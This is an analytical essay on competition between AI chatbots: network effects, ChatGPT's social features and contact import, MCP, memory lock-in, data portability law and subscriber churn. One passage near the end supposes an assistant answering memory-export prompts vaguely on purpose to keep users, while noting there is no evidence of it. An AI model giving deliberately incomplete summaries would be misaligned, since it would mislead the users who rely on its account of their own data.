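According to figures Google presented in court in 2025, Gemini, which comes with many phones, had 350 million monthly users and 35 million daily users that March, so about 10% of its monthly users opened it on a given day. Google estimated that ChatGPT, which most of its users had sought out, had 600 million monthly and 160 million daily users, or about 27%. The comparison is rough, but preinstallation may have brought Gemini many people who tried it only once or twice. Both have grown a great deal since, and Gemini has improved, so its current users may be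 more committed.

Microsoft built an earlier assistant, Cortana, into Windows 10 in 2015 and withdrew it in 2023 because too few people used it. But Teams, which Microsoft bundled with its office software, had 320 million monthly users by 2023. When an employer chose Teams for the whole company, staff had to use it because their colleagues did. An employer can choose Copilot in the same way, but unless it blocks other assistants, an employee can still draft a report with Claude and send it to a colleague who uses Copilot.

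## ChatGPT's contact import, group chats and apps

OpenAI lacks the network effect that made Facebook hard to leave for people whose friends were all on it. It has more reason to want one than Google or Microsoft do, because it has no widely used phone operating system or office software to build ChatGPT into. Since 2025 it has tried several features that make its products more useful when a user's friends or colleagues use them too.

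| Feature | What people could do together | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app | Post AI-generated videos and remix other people's | September 2025 to April 2026 |
| Group chats | Talk to ChatGPT in a group of up to 20 | November 2025; no new chats since July 2026 |
| Contact import | Find and follow people they know | Since February 2026 |
| Space | Edit shared pages and files | Reached Plus subscribers from November 2026 |

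OpenAI has also invited other companies to offer apps inside ChatGPT, which could create an indirect network effect.

### Group chats and Sora

Group chats let several people use ChatGPT in one conversation, for example to plan a trip with friends. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) explains that users could add people directly or send them a link, and that each participant set up a short profile. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow the conversation and decide when to answer. Only its answers counted towards usage limits, so people could write to each other without using up their allowance.

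Axios noted that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could bring in many friends by inviting them. If each user had brought in 0.05 new people on average, and each new person had brought in another 0.05, ChatGPT would have gained about 42 million users, or 5%. That would have been a modest gain for a product that was already growing fast without invitations.

Getting groups to talk in ChatGPT at all was harder. Most groups of friends already have a chat on WhatsApp or a similar app, and a member can paste an answer from ChatGPT into it. WhatsApp groups can also ask Meta AI.

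Since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to start or join a group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. People can still read their old chats and, outside the UK, keep writing in them for now. OpenAI called the feature a pilot and said it was simplifying the product.

Sora was closer to a social network, and AP (2026) called it a "social media app". Users could put consenting friends in their videos, which gave them a reason to want their friends on the app. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* reports that the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day, despite being invitation-only, and a million soon afterwards. By January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 on Apple's US App Store.

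OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March and shut the app on 26 April (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). The company was short of computing power, and Sora used a lot of it (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). OpenAI was also turning towards business products before a possible stock market listing (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026).

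Sora's failure is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether people want a social network of AI videos. Instagram could grow for years before earning much because storing a photo costs almost nothing. Every Sora video needed expensive computing, so growth made the app harder to keep running. But Sora fell in the rankings before it closed, which suggests that its network effect was too weak to keep people coming back.

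### How the contact import works

In February 2026 OpenAI began letting people look for their contacts among its users. beSpacific's *Watch Out* quotes a PCMag report that OpenAI had changed its privacy policy to say the feature would help people "find friends". According to Slashdot's *Your Friends Could Be Sharing Your Phone Number with ChatGPT* (2026), PCMag also asked why anyone would follow someone on ChatGPT, and suggested that the import might make it easier to invite people to group chats or prepare for the social network that OpenAI was reportedly building.

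OpenAI describes the process in one help page for its users and OpenAI in another for people without an account:

1. The user gives OpenAI access to the phone's address book. The phone sends OpenAI the phone numbers, without names or email addresses.
2. OpenAI hashes each number, which means that it turns the number into a fixed code. The same number always produces the same code.
3. OpenAI compares the codes with those of its account holders and suggests any matches as people to follow. Someone whom the user follows may get a notification and can follow back.
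4. OpenAI deletes the contact list but may keep the codes, including those that match nobody. It stores them with a link to the user who uploaded them.
5. OpenAI keeps checking the stored codes against its accounts. If a contact later signs up with the same phone number, it can tell the user who uploaded that number.

ChatGPT's contact import collects much less data than the address-book uploads of Path and LinkedIn did. It doesn't collect birthdays or email addresses, and OpenAI does not describe sending invitations to people who aren't users. But OpenAI keeps information about contacts who don't match a user, without their consent.

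Even if few people use the import, it can give OpenAI the phone numbers of many non-users. If 50 ChatGPT users have a man's number in their phones and only 1% of users upload their contacts, the chance that OpenAI receives his number is about 40%. If he later joins with that number, OpenAI may notify anyone who uploaded it, including a former partner or an employer.

Contact import has also outlasted its main purpose. In April 2026 OpenAI still gave group chats as the example of a service in which people might want to find each other, but it retired group chats in July. The US privacy policy updated on 10 September still includes the clause on contacts, though that doesn't prove that many people still use the feature or can easily find it in the app.

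### Why hashing protects little

Nobody can calculate a phone number directly from its hash, but anyone can guess a number, hash it and see whether the result matches. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tries a billion a second covers them all in ten seconds. Partly for this reason, FTC staff warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed phone numbers as anonymous.

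Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured how fast such guessing works in practice in *All the Numbers are US*, a 2021 study of mobile messengers. They found about 118 billion mobile numbers worldwide that could plausibly be registered with WhatsApp, including 0.5 billion in the United States. Their two graphics processors could in theory hash 9.5 billion numbers a second, but with standard software they reached about 105 million at best, enough to cover 10 billion numbers in about a minute and a half.

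An attacker can also do most of the computation in advance. The researchers built a rainbow table, which stores only the beginnings and ends of long chains of phone numbers and hashes, so a computer can quickly reconstruct the part it needs. The table took a day to make on an ordinary computer and filled 24 gigabytes. It recovered more than 99.99% of the numbers, processing 10,000 in under nine minutes. The researchers concluded that hashing phone numbers "does not provide any protection".

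Their tests used SHA-1, an old hash function, and OpenAI does not say which function it uses. A deliberately slow function would slow down attempts to recover phone numbers by guessing. If each guess took a tenth of a second, trying all US mobile numbers would need 50 million seconds of processor time. That would deter a lone hacker, but a company with 1,000 processors could finish in 14 hours.

OpenAI could also mix a secret key into every hash, so that a thief who copied the hashes but not the key could no longer test guesses at the phone numbers. OpenAI does not report using such a key. Even with one, the company could still test guesses itself, because it needs the key to check new accounts, and a court could still order it to look up a particular number.

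OpenAI can learn from the codes without reversing them. If a hundred users have uploaded the same code, they all have the same person or business in their contacts. Once that person opens an account with the number, OpenAI can see which users had it. Because OpenAI hashes the numbers only after receiving them, users also have to trust it not to keep the originals.

OpenAI's advertising system shows that a hashed phone number can still be used to identify an individual. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), which summarises tests by the news site 404 Media, reports that advertisers can upload phone numbers, hashed or not, for OpenAI to match to ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours, that advertisers cannot see who matched, and that a list must have at least 25,000 matches before advertisers can target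 it.

The advertising system is separate from the contact import. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists only one purpose for contact data, which is to find contacts and report when they join. The *US privacy policy* gives the same purpose, but a later table gives one list of uses for contact data and other data together, and that list includes personalised advertisements. The US wording restricts the use of contacts for advertising less, but it doesn't show that OpenAI uses them that way.

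OpenAI could tell users when their friends join without storing users' hashed contacts. The messaging app Signal did this when Hagen and colleagues studied it. Each phone periodically re-sent its hashed contacts, which Signal checked but did not keep. WhatsApp and Telegram stored contacts on their servers, which allowed faster updates. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, protects privacy better because two parties can find the entries they share without revealing the others, but the researchers considered it too slow for services with billions of users.

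### What a non-user can do

Non-users who don't want their number uploaded can only ask their friends not to do it. OpenAI describes no way to block a number in advance. Friends can turn off the app's access to their contacts in their phone settings, but OpenAI does not promise that this deletes the codes it already has.

Europeans have the clearest rights. They can ask OpenAI, through its privacy portal or by email, to give them access to their data or delete it, and they can complain to a data protection authority. They can also object to the processing, because OpenAI relies on its own and its users' "legitimate interests" rather than on the non-user's consent. Americans' rights vary by state, and OpenAI's general list of them includes deletion but no right to object.

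OpenAI warns non-users that their ability to use these rights "may be limited" because the import takes only seconds. That reason makes little sense for codes that OpenAI stores and checks repeatedly. To answer a deletion request, it could hash the person's number, find the matching code in its records and remove it. The deletion might not last, however, because another friend could upload the number the next day. To block the number permanently, OpenAI would have to keep its code on a list of numbers to ignore, which a person could reasonably prefer to having it linked to their friends.

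European regulators have considered a similar system. In 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain its data use properly, including to non-users. WhatsApp had hashed non-users' phone numbers so that each code stood for a small group of numbers. The regulators still treated the codes as personal data. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court. OpenAI doesn't describe grouping numbers this way, so its codes should be easier to connect to one person. No authority appears to have ruled on OpenAI's import yet.

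Someone who joins ChatGPT later can avoid a match by signing up with an email address, where OpenAI allows it, and not adding their phone number.

### Apps inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT could also keep users through other companies' apps, as Facebook did with its developer platform, if the best travel and shopping apps worked only in ChatGPT. Hagiu and Wright thought this was a more promising way for OpenAI to become dominant than data.

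OpenAI has tried this several times. In March 2023 it introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services such as Expedia, and closed them a year later. By then it had moved on to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make by writing instructions and adding files. It opened the GPT Store for them in January 2024 and said users had already made more than 3 million.

That number was large because a custom GPT took minutes to make, and it is weak evidence of how many people used one made by somebody else. OpenAI promised to pay popular creators but first tested payments with a small group in the United States. Although a GPT worked only in ChatGPT, this gave OpenAI little protection from competitors because users could copy most GPTs' instructions into Gemini or Claude.

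In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps that appear inside ChatGPT conversations. Someone looking for a house, for example, can ask for three bedrooms near a school and get an interactive map from the property site Zillow. Booking.com, Canva and Spotify were also among the first partners. Unlike most custom GPTs, these apps offer things a rival can't easily copy, such as property listings or a user's playlists.

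OpenAI went further in September 2026 and let developers launch their own "native experiences" in ChatGPT, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). It promoted this by citing ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A developer could in principle reach all of them, but most may never open a particular app.

Uptake among business software companies is easier to see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work for Data Teams* lists plugins for Microsoft Power BI, Tableau, Snowflake and other data tools, and administrators can choose which ones their staff can use. ChatGPT can also start a task when a Gmail message arrives or something changes on the code-sharing site GitHub (OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*). Google owns Gmail, and Microsoft owns GitHub and Power BI, so OpenAI's catalogue depends partly on companies that have their own assistants.

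These apps differ from the much larger number of products that use OpenAI's models through its API. A bank that runs its customer service on GPT-6 pays OpenAI, but its customers don't have to use ChatGPT and may not know which model answers them. If the bank switches to Claude, its customers don't have to do anything. These products bring OpenAI revenue without making ChatGPT more valuable to its users.

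### One connector for many assistants

Apps can tie users to ChatGPT only if rival assistants lack the same apps. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, makes that less likely because it gives assistants and other software a common way to communicate.

A hotel site, for example, runs a program called an MCP server. The server lists the available actions, such as searching for rooms, and the details each one needs. When a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the assistant's model picks the search action and fills in the city and dates. The assistant sends this request to the server, gets back a list of rooms and uses it to answer the user. Any assistant that supports MCP can use the same server.

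Connecting 5 assistants to 1,000 services without a standard would take up to 5,000 separate connectors. A shared standard reduces this to 1,005 implementations, one for each assistant and each service.

The standard can also make it worthwhile for developers to adapt their apps to small assistants, which can then offer the same apps as large ones. Suppose an app earns 10 cents a year for each user of an assistant that offers it. If adapting the app to another assistant costs $50,000, the developer recovers the cost within a year only if that assistant has at least 500,000 users. If a shared connector reduces the cost to $2,000, 20,000 users are enough.

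The chatbots in the earlier example had a quality of 3 and 5 for the user. If a full set of apps is worth another 3 points and only the weaker chatbot has them, it wins by 6 to 5. The better chatbot wins if it also has more than a third of the apps, measured by value. Apps that work on every chatbot favour neither.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support soon afterwards. OpenAI also based its ChatGPT apps on the standard. In December 2025, when there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Katz and Shapiro's model suggests that OpenAI, which had the largest audience, would have resisted a shared standard, but the company presumably valued access to existing connectors more than keeping its own apps exclusive.

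Even with MCP, some assistants are better places to do business than others. OpenAI decides which apps to admit to ChatGPT and which one to suggest when someone asks for a hotel. A service can also refuse to work with an assistant, as Amazon did when it sued Perplexity over its shopping agent. A user who changes assistants has to connect each account again, which takes some effort but far less than persuading friends to move.

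### Anthropic and Windsurf

A shared standard for apps doesn't guarantee that developers can get the AI model they need. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding tool. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave this as a major reason for the cut, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article credited to ChatGPT. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

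Facebook had similarly cut off Vine because Twitter owned it. But Vine had no other source for people's Facebook friends, whereas Windsurf could offer models from OpenAI and Google, and its customers could connect their own Claude accounts. Windsurf was vulnerable because its users were not locked in, so the many programmers who preferred Claude could get it in a competing code editor the same day.

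OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology. Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of Windsurf that month, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. The restriction lasted only weeks, but a small company could fail in that time.

In August 2025 Anthropic also ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken terms against using the service to build a competing product. OpenAI kept its API open to Anthropic. Refusing to supply a direct rival is easier to defend than cutting off a customer because a rival might buy it. An independent developer can't control rumours that a rival will buy it, so it has good reason to support several models from the start, which makes it less dependent on each supplier.

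### Evans's case against an AI network effect

The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026) that OpenAI has no network effect like those of Windows or Instagram. About half a dozen organisations make leading models of similar quality and overtake each other every few weeks. Evans knows of no way for one of them to build a lead that the others could never match with enough money and effort. With Windows, by contrast, developers had to write for the system that had the users, and people then had to buy that system to get the software.

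OpenAI's social features support this view. The company has one of the world's best-known consumer brands and hundreds of millions of users, but it could not turn either group chats or a video app into a lasting network. A later attempt might succeed, but these two failures in under a year show that a chatbot's huge audience does not automatically become a community. ChatGPT's users mostly came to ask questions, and their friends were already on other platforms.

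Evans also thinks ChatGPT's audience is less committed than its size suggests. Only about 5% of users paid, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. He expects competition to shift to brand and distribution, where Google and Meta are strong. Yet ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in the year to September 2026, while its social features were failing. People evidently have other reasons to use it, but growth alone doesn't show whether they would stay if a better assistant appeared.

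His comparison with Google Search is less convincing. Evans lists search with Windows and Instagram as a market where a large share reinforced itself so strongly that rivals could not overcome it by spending money. The research on Bing suggests that Google owes its lead less to extra user data than to people who never try the alternative. If so, OpenAI could also benefit from people not trying its rivals, even without a network effect.

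Evans expected companies to support both OpenAI's and Google's standards if the two differed, since this takes much less code than writing separate iPhone and Android apps, and AI can write the code. MCP has made supporting several assistants easier still. Snowflake, Databricks and Tableau, which all have ChatGPT plugins, also offer MCP servers for other assistants. Evans adds that many companies will not want to become an invisible service behind somebody else's chatbot. The delivery company Instacart, for example, makes its profits from ads shoppers see in its own app.

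OpenAI hopes that people will use their ChatGPT account to connect all these services, but Evans doubts that this would make one company dominant. Leaving an account that held a person's logins, payments and past orders would be inconvenient, mostly because of switching costs rather than a network effect.

Evans leaves open that new products could change this, and products for shared work are the most likely to do so. A team that keeps its plans, files and AI agents in one ChatGPT workspace has to move them together, much as an office has to agree on Microsoft Teams. OpenAI's Space is such a product, but 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 스페이스, 월 20달러 플러스로 확대…무료 계정은 공유 페이지조차 못 연다*, reports that people with free accounts cannot even open a shared page. If two members of an eight-person club pay for Plus at $20 a month, the other six would have to spend a total of $120 a month to read the club's plans. Free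 access would spread Space faster, as it did for Facebook, but OpenAI would then have to pay for the computing the extra users need.

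## Chatbot memory and the right to take it elsewhere

Someone who uses ChatGPT without other people may still find it hard to leave after two years of telling it about their job, health and family, because a new assistant would start without that information. Memory is therefore valuable to a company like OpenAI, whose group chats and video app failed to create a network.

### From saved notes to background summaries

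A language model does not change when a person chats with it. It produces each answer from the text it receives, so a company makes a chatbot seem to remember a user by adding stored information about them to that text. If the company has stored a note that the user is vegetarian, the model receives the note along with a request for dinner ideas and can suggest meals without meat.

Some of this information comes from a list of saved facts, which grows when the user asks the assistant to remember something or mentions something useful. The software can also search old chats for passages related to a new question. In a more recent method, a model reads many old chats in the background and writes a summary of the user, which it keeps revising.

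ChatGPT's memory started as a list of saved facts. OpenAI began testing it with a small group in February 2024 and had extended it to free users by September (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the list could hold a couple of thousand tokens (roughly 1,500 words).

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a paying subscriber's past chats. Free users got a lighter version in June. Willison (2025) wrote that the change made a huge difference, and he did not always like it. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign naming a town he had mentioned in earlier chats.

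The 2025 version also introduced background summaries, which OpenAI calls "dreaming". They supplemented the saved facts until June 2026, when OpenAI made an improved version the basis of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the old notes went out of date. Someone who had asked for a restaurant in Singapore might still get suggestions there after flying home. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which let it begin offering them the feature.

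In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT correctly recalled facts about the user 82.8% of the time in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. It followed the user's preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%. These tests don't show whether better memory makes customers stay.

ChatGPT can now use past chats, saved facts, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details. Removing a fact completely can require deleting the saved memory, the original chat and any file that mentions it. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the information. Because users can't see exactly what ChatGPT has stored about them, it is hard for them to know whether they have taken all of it to a new assistant.

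### What a user would leave behind

A user who changes assistants can lose four different things, and they are not equally easy to move.

| What the user has built up | What the user can export | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chats | A file with the full text | Upload it, if the new assistant accepts it |
| Inferred profile | A summary written by the old assistant | Correct it and fill the gaps |
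| Connected accounts | Nothing, but the mail and files stay where they were | Connect each account again |
| Emotional attachment | Nothing | Get used to a different assistant |

The profile is harder to move than the chats because part of it is what the company has inferred about the user. ChatGPT can infer from hundreds of chats that a user prefers short answers or worries about money, even if the user never said so. A new assistant that receives all the chats could draw similar conclusions, but they may differ.

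Connected accounts favour companies that already hold a person's data. Google's *Make the switch* describes how Gemini can use Gmail, Photos and Search history if the user allows it. For example, it could plan a trip to Barcelona around the neighbourhood of the hotel the user chose in an earlier chat. A user who leaves Gemini for Claude can connect Gmail to Claude, but may not be able to give Claude the same access to their photos and searches.

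Emotional attachment to a chatbot may depend on how the model writes as well as on what it remembers. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users kept their accounts, chats and memories. Many still complained that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But only paying users could choose it, and they were about 5% of all users, so the share among them may have been around 2%.

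These users lost GPT-4o even though they stayed with OpenAI instead of moving to Claude. Attachment to a particular model therefore keeps people with a company only as long as the company offers that model. Nobody appears to have measured how often attachment stops people from changing assistants.

### Does memory create stronger lock-in than a social network?

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) calls memory the strongest lock-in mechanism so far and suggests that changing assistants could come to feel like losing part of one's mind. The essay calls this lock-in "Network Effect 2.0", although it is a switching cost rather than a network effect.

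Brcic also argues that the value of memory grows faster than its size, because an assistant can combine stored facts. The argument draws on Metcalfe's law and on Reed's law, which values a network by the number of groups its members could form. Ten stored facts make about 1,000 possible combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. But most combinations are useless, like most of the possible connections in a large network. An assistant gains little, for example, from combining the facts that a user is vegetarian and owns a blue car. The first few facts about a person's work and tastes probably help much more than the thousandth.

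The essay does not measure lock-in. Its evidence includes Brcic's own preference for the assistant with the longest shared history when a task is complex. It proposes useful tests, such as measuring how much productivity people lose when they switch assistants and how long a new assistant takes to catch up, and checking whether people with memory turned on stay longer than people without it.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) is more about power than switching. Two people forget most of what they have said to each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI company can keep and search the whole history, while the customer forgets. If a customer disputes a refused loan, for example, the company could cite old conversations that the customer can no longer check.

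This theory has also not yet been tested. The paper predicts, among other things, that the harm is greater in long relationships about health or money, and smaller when users can see and delete what the company stores. An export would help with the loan dispute because both parties would have the record. But leaving does not by itself remove the imbalance, since the old company may still have its copy.

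The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) likewise expects lasting advantage to depend increasingly on understanding individuals over time and less on network size alone. This is plausible for assistants but less so for WhatsApp.

### Can AI do the moving?

The main reply is that AI makes data easy to move. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes how an agent could match the old system's records to the new one's, test the result and run both systems side by side until the new one works. A business could change its payroll software this way without weeks of manual work. The remaining obstacle would be checking for serious errors. Moving an assistant's memory raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A user who transfers 500 remembered facts has to notice if the one about a nut allergy is missing.

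In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that companies can no longer keep data in by refusing to build an export tool, because an agent can operate a website as a person would, copy the data on the screen, and convert it into whatever form the new service needs.

The argument that AI agents will end lock-in rests partly on measurements of how well they use websites. On WebArena, a set of tasks on test websites, the success rate of agents rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human rate of 78.24%. But WebArena does not test whether agents can move a person's chat history completely and correctly, and the prediction that they will end lock-in remains unproven. Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents may omit data or invent connections between fields, and that websites already try to block them. They also warn that users could become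 locked in to the agent that connects all their services.

Their argument works better for chats than for the inferred profile. An agent can copy any conversation the user can open, but not conclusions the company never displays. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes an exception for this kind of information. A company that wanted to keep its users could let them take every chat and still withhold the most useful part of its memory. Subscription data can help show whether memory actually keeps people from leaving.

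### A move from ChatGPT to Gemini

AI companies have an obvious reason to make it easy to import data, because it helps them win a rival's customers. Google offers two ways to do so, which can be used together:

1. The user requests an export in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI emails a link to a ZIP file of the user's chats.
2. The user uploads this file to Gemini. As 9to5Google reports, the old chats then appear in Gemini's side panel with an icon that marks them as imports. The user can search and delete them. Uploading a later export adds any new chats and overwrites the earlier copies.
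3. To move the profile, the user copies a prompt from Gemini's settings and pastes it into ChatGPT. The prompt asks for a summary of everything ChatGPT knows about the user from past conversations.
4. The user pastes the answer into Gemini and clicks "Add memory", according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.
5. The user connects email, calendar and other accounts again, and decides whether to delete the old chats or keep both assistants.

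Google first left Europe out of the rollout of its import tools, but The Decoder reported in May 2026 that it was bringing them there, along with a Gemini memory that is on by default. Google's November post *ICYMI* (2026) still promotes both methods.

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services, while Claude takes a summary instead. A Taiwanese guide, *換AI不用重教一次！Claude⇄ChatGPT雙向搬家* (蘇, 2026), covers moving memories, chats and skills (reusable instructions for particular tasks) both ways between Claude and ChatGPT, with limits that depend on the user's plan, device and account.

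Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, says switching is simple for people who know where to look. The title is an overstatement, however, because a summary of two years of chats has to leave out nearly all of them. Uploading the chats themselves preserves more, but gend.co's *How to Import ChatGPT & Claude Chat History to Gemini* notes that Gemini imports only text, so images and project files do not transfer.

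An incomplete import may still be good enough. Suppose ChatGPT has stored 1,000 facts about a user, and the second most useful fact is worth half as much as the most useful, the third a third as much, and so on. The top 100 facts then account for 69% of the total value.

In the earlier example, the user's chatbot had a quality of 3 and a rival had a quality of 5. If memory adds 3 points, the old chatbot scores 6 and the user stays. A rival that receives the top 100 facts scores about 7.1, or 6.1 if the effort of moving takes away 1 point, so the user gains by switching even though 900 facts are missing.

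This works only if the old assistant includes the right facts in its summary. The company that owns the assistant would benefit if it answered such prompts briefly or vaguely. There is no evidence that any company has made its assistant do this, but users could hardly tell a deliberately poor summary from an ordinary one. The raw chats are a useful safeguard because the new assistant can write its own summary from them.

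No published test appears to measure how much of an assistant's usefulness carries over when a user switches to another. Researchers could easily run one. Volunteers would put the same 50 personal questions to their old assistant, to a new one with their imported memories and to a new one without them, then rate the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

### The privacy cost of moving everything

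The easiest way to move to another chatbot is to upload the whole file of exported data, which may include details of a health scare, a job search or a quarrel with a sister. The new company then holds the data under its own terms, including its rules on using it to train models, while the old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it. Someone who switches for better privacy could therefore end up with two companies holding the same personal information.

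The export file is also a risk. Anyone who steals the laptop it is on can read years of private conversations. Tech and Social Cohesion, which takes a peacebuilding perspective, points out that such a file on a phone could endanger an activist at a checkpoint. The summary prompt poses a smaller risk of the same kind, because someone with a few minutes on an unlocked phone could use it to get a profile of the owner.

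In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, released Selective Memory, a free tool that gives users finer control over which parts of their chatbot history they transfer. It reads an export from ChatGPT or Claude and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which ones to keep and what to black out, then gets a cleaned file to upload. The tool runs entirely on the user's own computer.

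Selective Memory looks for keywords and patterns, so it can miss sensitive conversations that contain no obvious ones. For example, it could miss "She hasn't eaten since Tuesday," which may reveal more about someone's health than a question about vitamins. Users also have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one. At ten seconds each, reviewing 2,000 chats would take about five and a half hours. CDT built the tool as a demonstration to persuade AI companies to offer something similar. They should, because few people will do this much work before trying a new assistant.

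Removing sensitive chats does not fully solve the problem of other people's data. The sister in the quarrel never agreed to let ChatGPT have her side of the story, let alone Google. Contact import raised a similar problem, because users handed over information about people who had no say. But an address book usually contains names and phone numbers, while a chat may describe a friend's divorce or a colleague's drinking. A tool could hide names, but anyone who knows the user could still narrow "my sister" down to one or two people.

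### What the law lets users take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive personal data they have "provided" to a company in a structured, machine-readable format. The right applies to data that the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Users can also have the company send the data directly to another company where this is technically feasible. The nonprofit Data Transfer Initiative works on moving data between services. Its *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) found that direct transfer between assistants was still mostly unfinished, so users have to move the file themselves.

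In 2017 the European data protection authorities issued guidelines on what "provided" means. They included data that a company observes, such as a search history or the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but excluded what the company infers from it. For a chatbot, provided data clearly includes the user's own messages and any fact the user asked it to save. It probably does not include the chatbot's own note that the user seems anxious about money. The chatbot's replies are harder to classify because they respond to the user but come from the company's model. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they were written without chatbots in mind.

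Using the Article 20 right also must not harm the rights of others. Under the guidelines, a company that receives data about a user's friends may use it to serve that user, but not to advertise to the friends or build profiles of them. Google could therefore use the imported record of the quarrel to help the user write an apology, but not to learn about the sister for its own purposes.

Article 15 of the GDPR partly fills the gap for inferred data. It lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including its inferences, normally within a month. The company need not supply this copy in a format designed for another service. That was a serious drawback with older software, which could not read a letter about someone's preferences, but it matters less now that AI assistants can. Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025)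 suggests that AI importers may not need a shared data format. Even so, the organisation has since developed a common format for conversations, presented in *AI & Data Portability*, which should make it easier to check that nothing is missing.

The Digital Markets Act goes further than the GDPR. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to provide free, continuous and real-time access to data that users provide or generate through their activity. A one-time export helps people who want to leave a service, but continuous access would also help people who use several at once (multihoming). A person could tell one assistant about a new job, and the other would be updated automatically.

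However, this duty applies only to services the European Commission has designated, which do not appear to include any standalone chatbot. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, above the law's threshold of 45 million. But the Commission would also have to place ChatGPT in one of the law's categories, such as search engines or virtual assistants, and apply its tests for company size and business users. Google Search and WhatsApp are already designated, so users could argue that the duty covers AI chats inside them. No ruling has settled this, or whether a chatbot's inference about a user counts as data generated by the user's activity.

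Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a starting date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their social graph, to another service and to support interoperability between networks. Interoperability matters more than data export for social media, because a copy of a friend list is of little use if the friends stay on the old network. A chatbot used alone does not have this problem, and the law does not cover it. A good data export could give chatbot users much of the freedom to switch that social media users need interoperability to get.

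Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue that portability law still serves companies better than individuals, and that people should hold their own data. For AI assistants, this would mean a personal memory store that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could read with the user's permission. To change assistants, the user would only have to give the new one permission. But most people would not run such a store themselves, so they would have to trust another company with all of their memories and would need a way to leave that company too.

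## How often chatbot customers switch

Most people in the United States who start paying for a chatbot stop within a year, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 114 billion card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Memory and habit might still make people reluctant to leave an assistant they have used for years.

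The records came from the payments company Fiserv. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the economists counted only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the data were more likely to show that person's main card. This left 82 million consumers. One of the four economists, a paid consultant to Fiserv, says the company did not direct the study.

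In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid for an AI service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all of the subscribers were on plans costing $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely as those earning under $50,000.

### How long subscribers stay

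Annual retention, the share of customers who still pay after a year, ranged from 20% to 45% across the four companies. If the same share *r* of customers stays each month, *r*^12 remain after a year, and the average customer stays 1/(1 − *r*) months. The figures below for individual companies come from 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

| Service | Still paying after a year | Stay each month, at a constant rate | Average stay |
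|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the study's range | 20% | 87% | 8 months |
| Google | 25% | 89% | 9 months |
| Anthropic | 30% | 90% | 10–11 months |
| xAI | 33% | 91% | 11 months |
| OpenAI | 45% | 94% | 15–16 months |
| Netflix and Spotify | almost 70% | 97% | almost 3 years |

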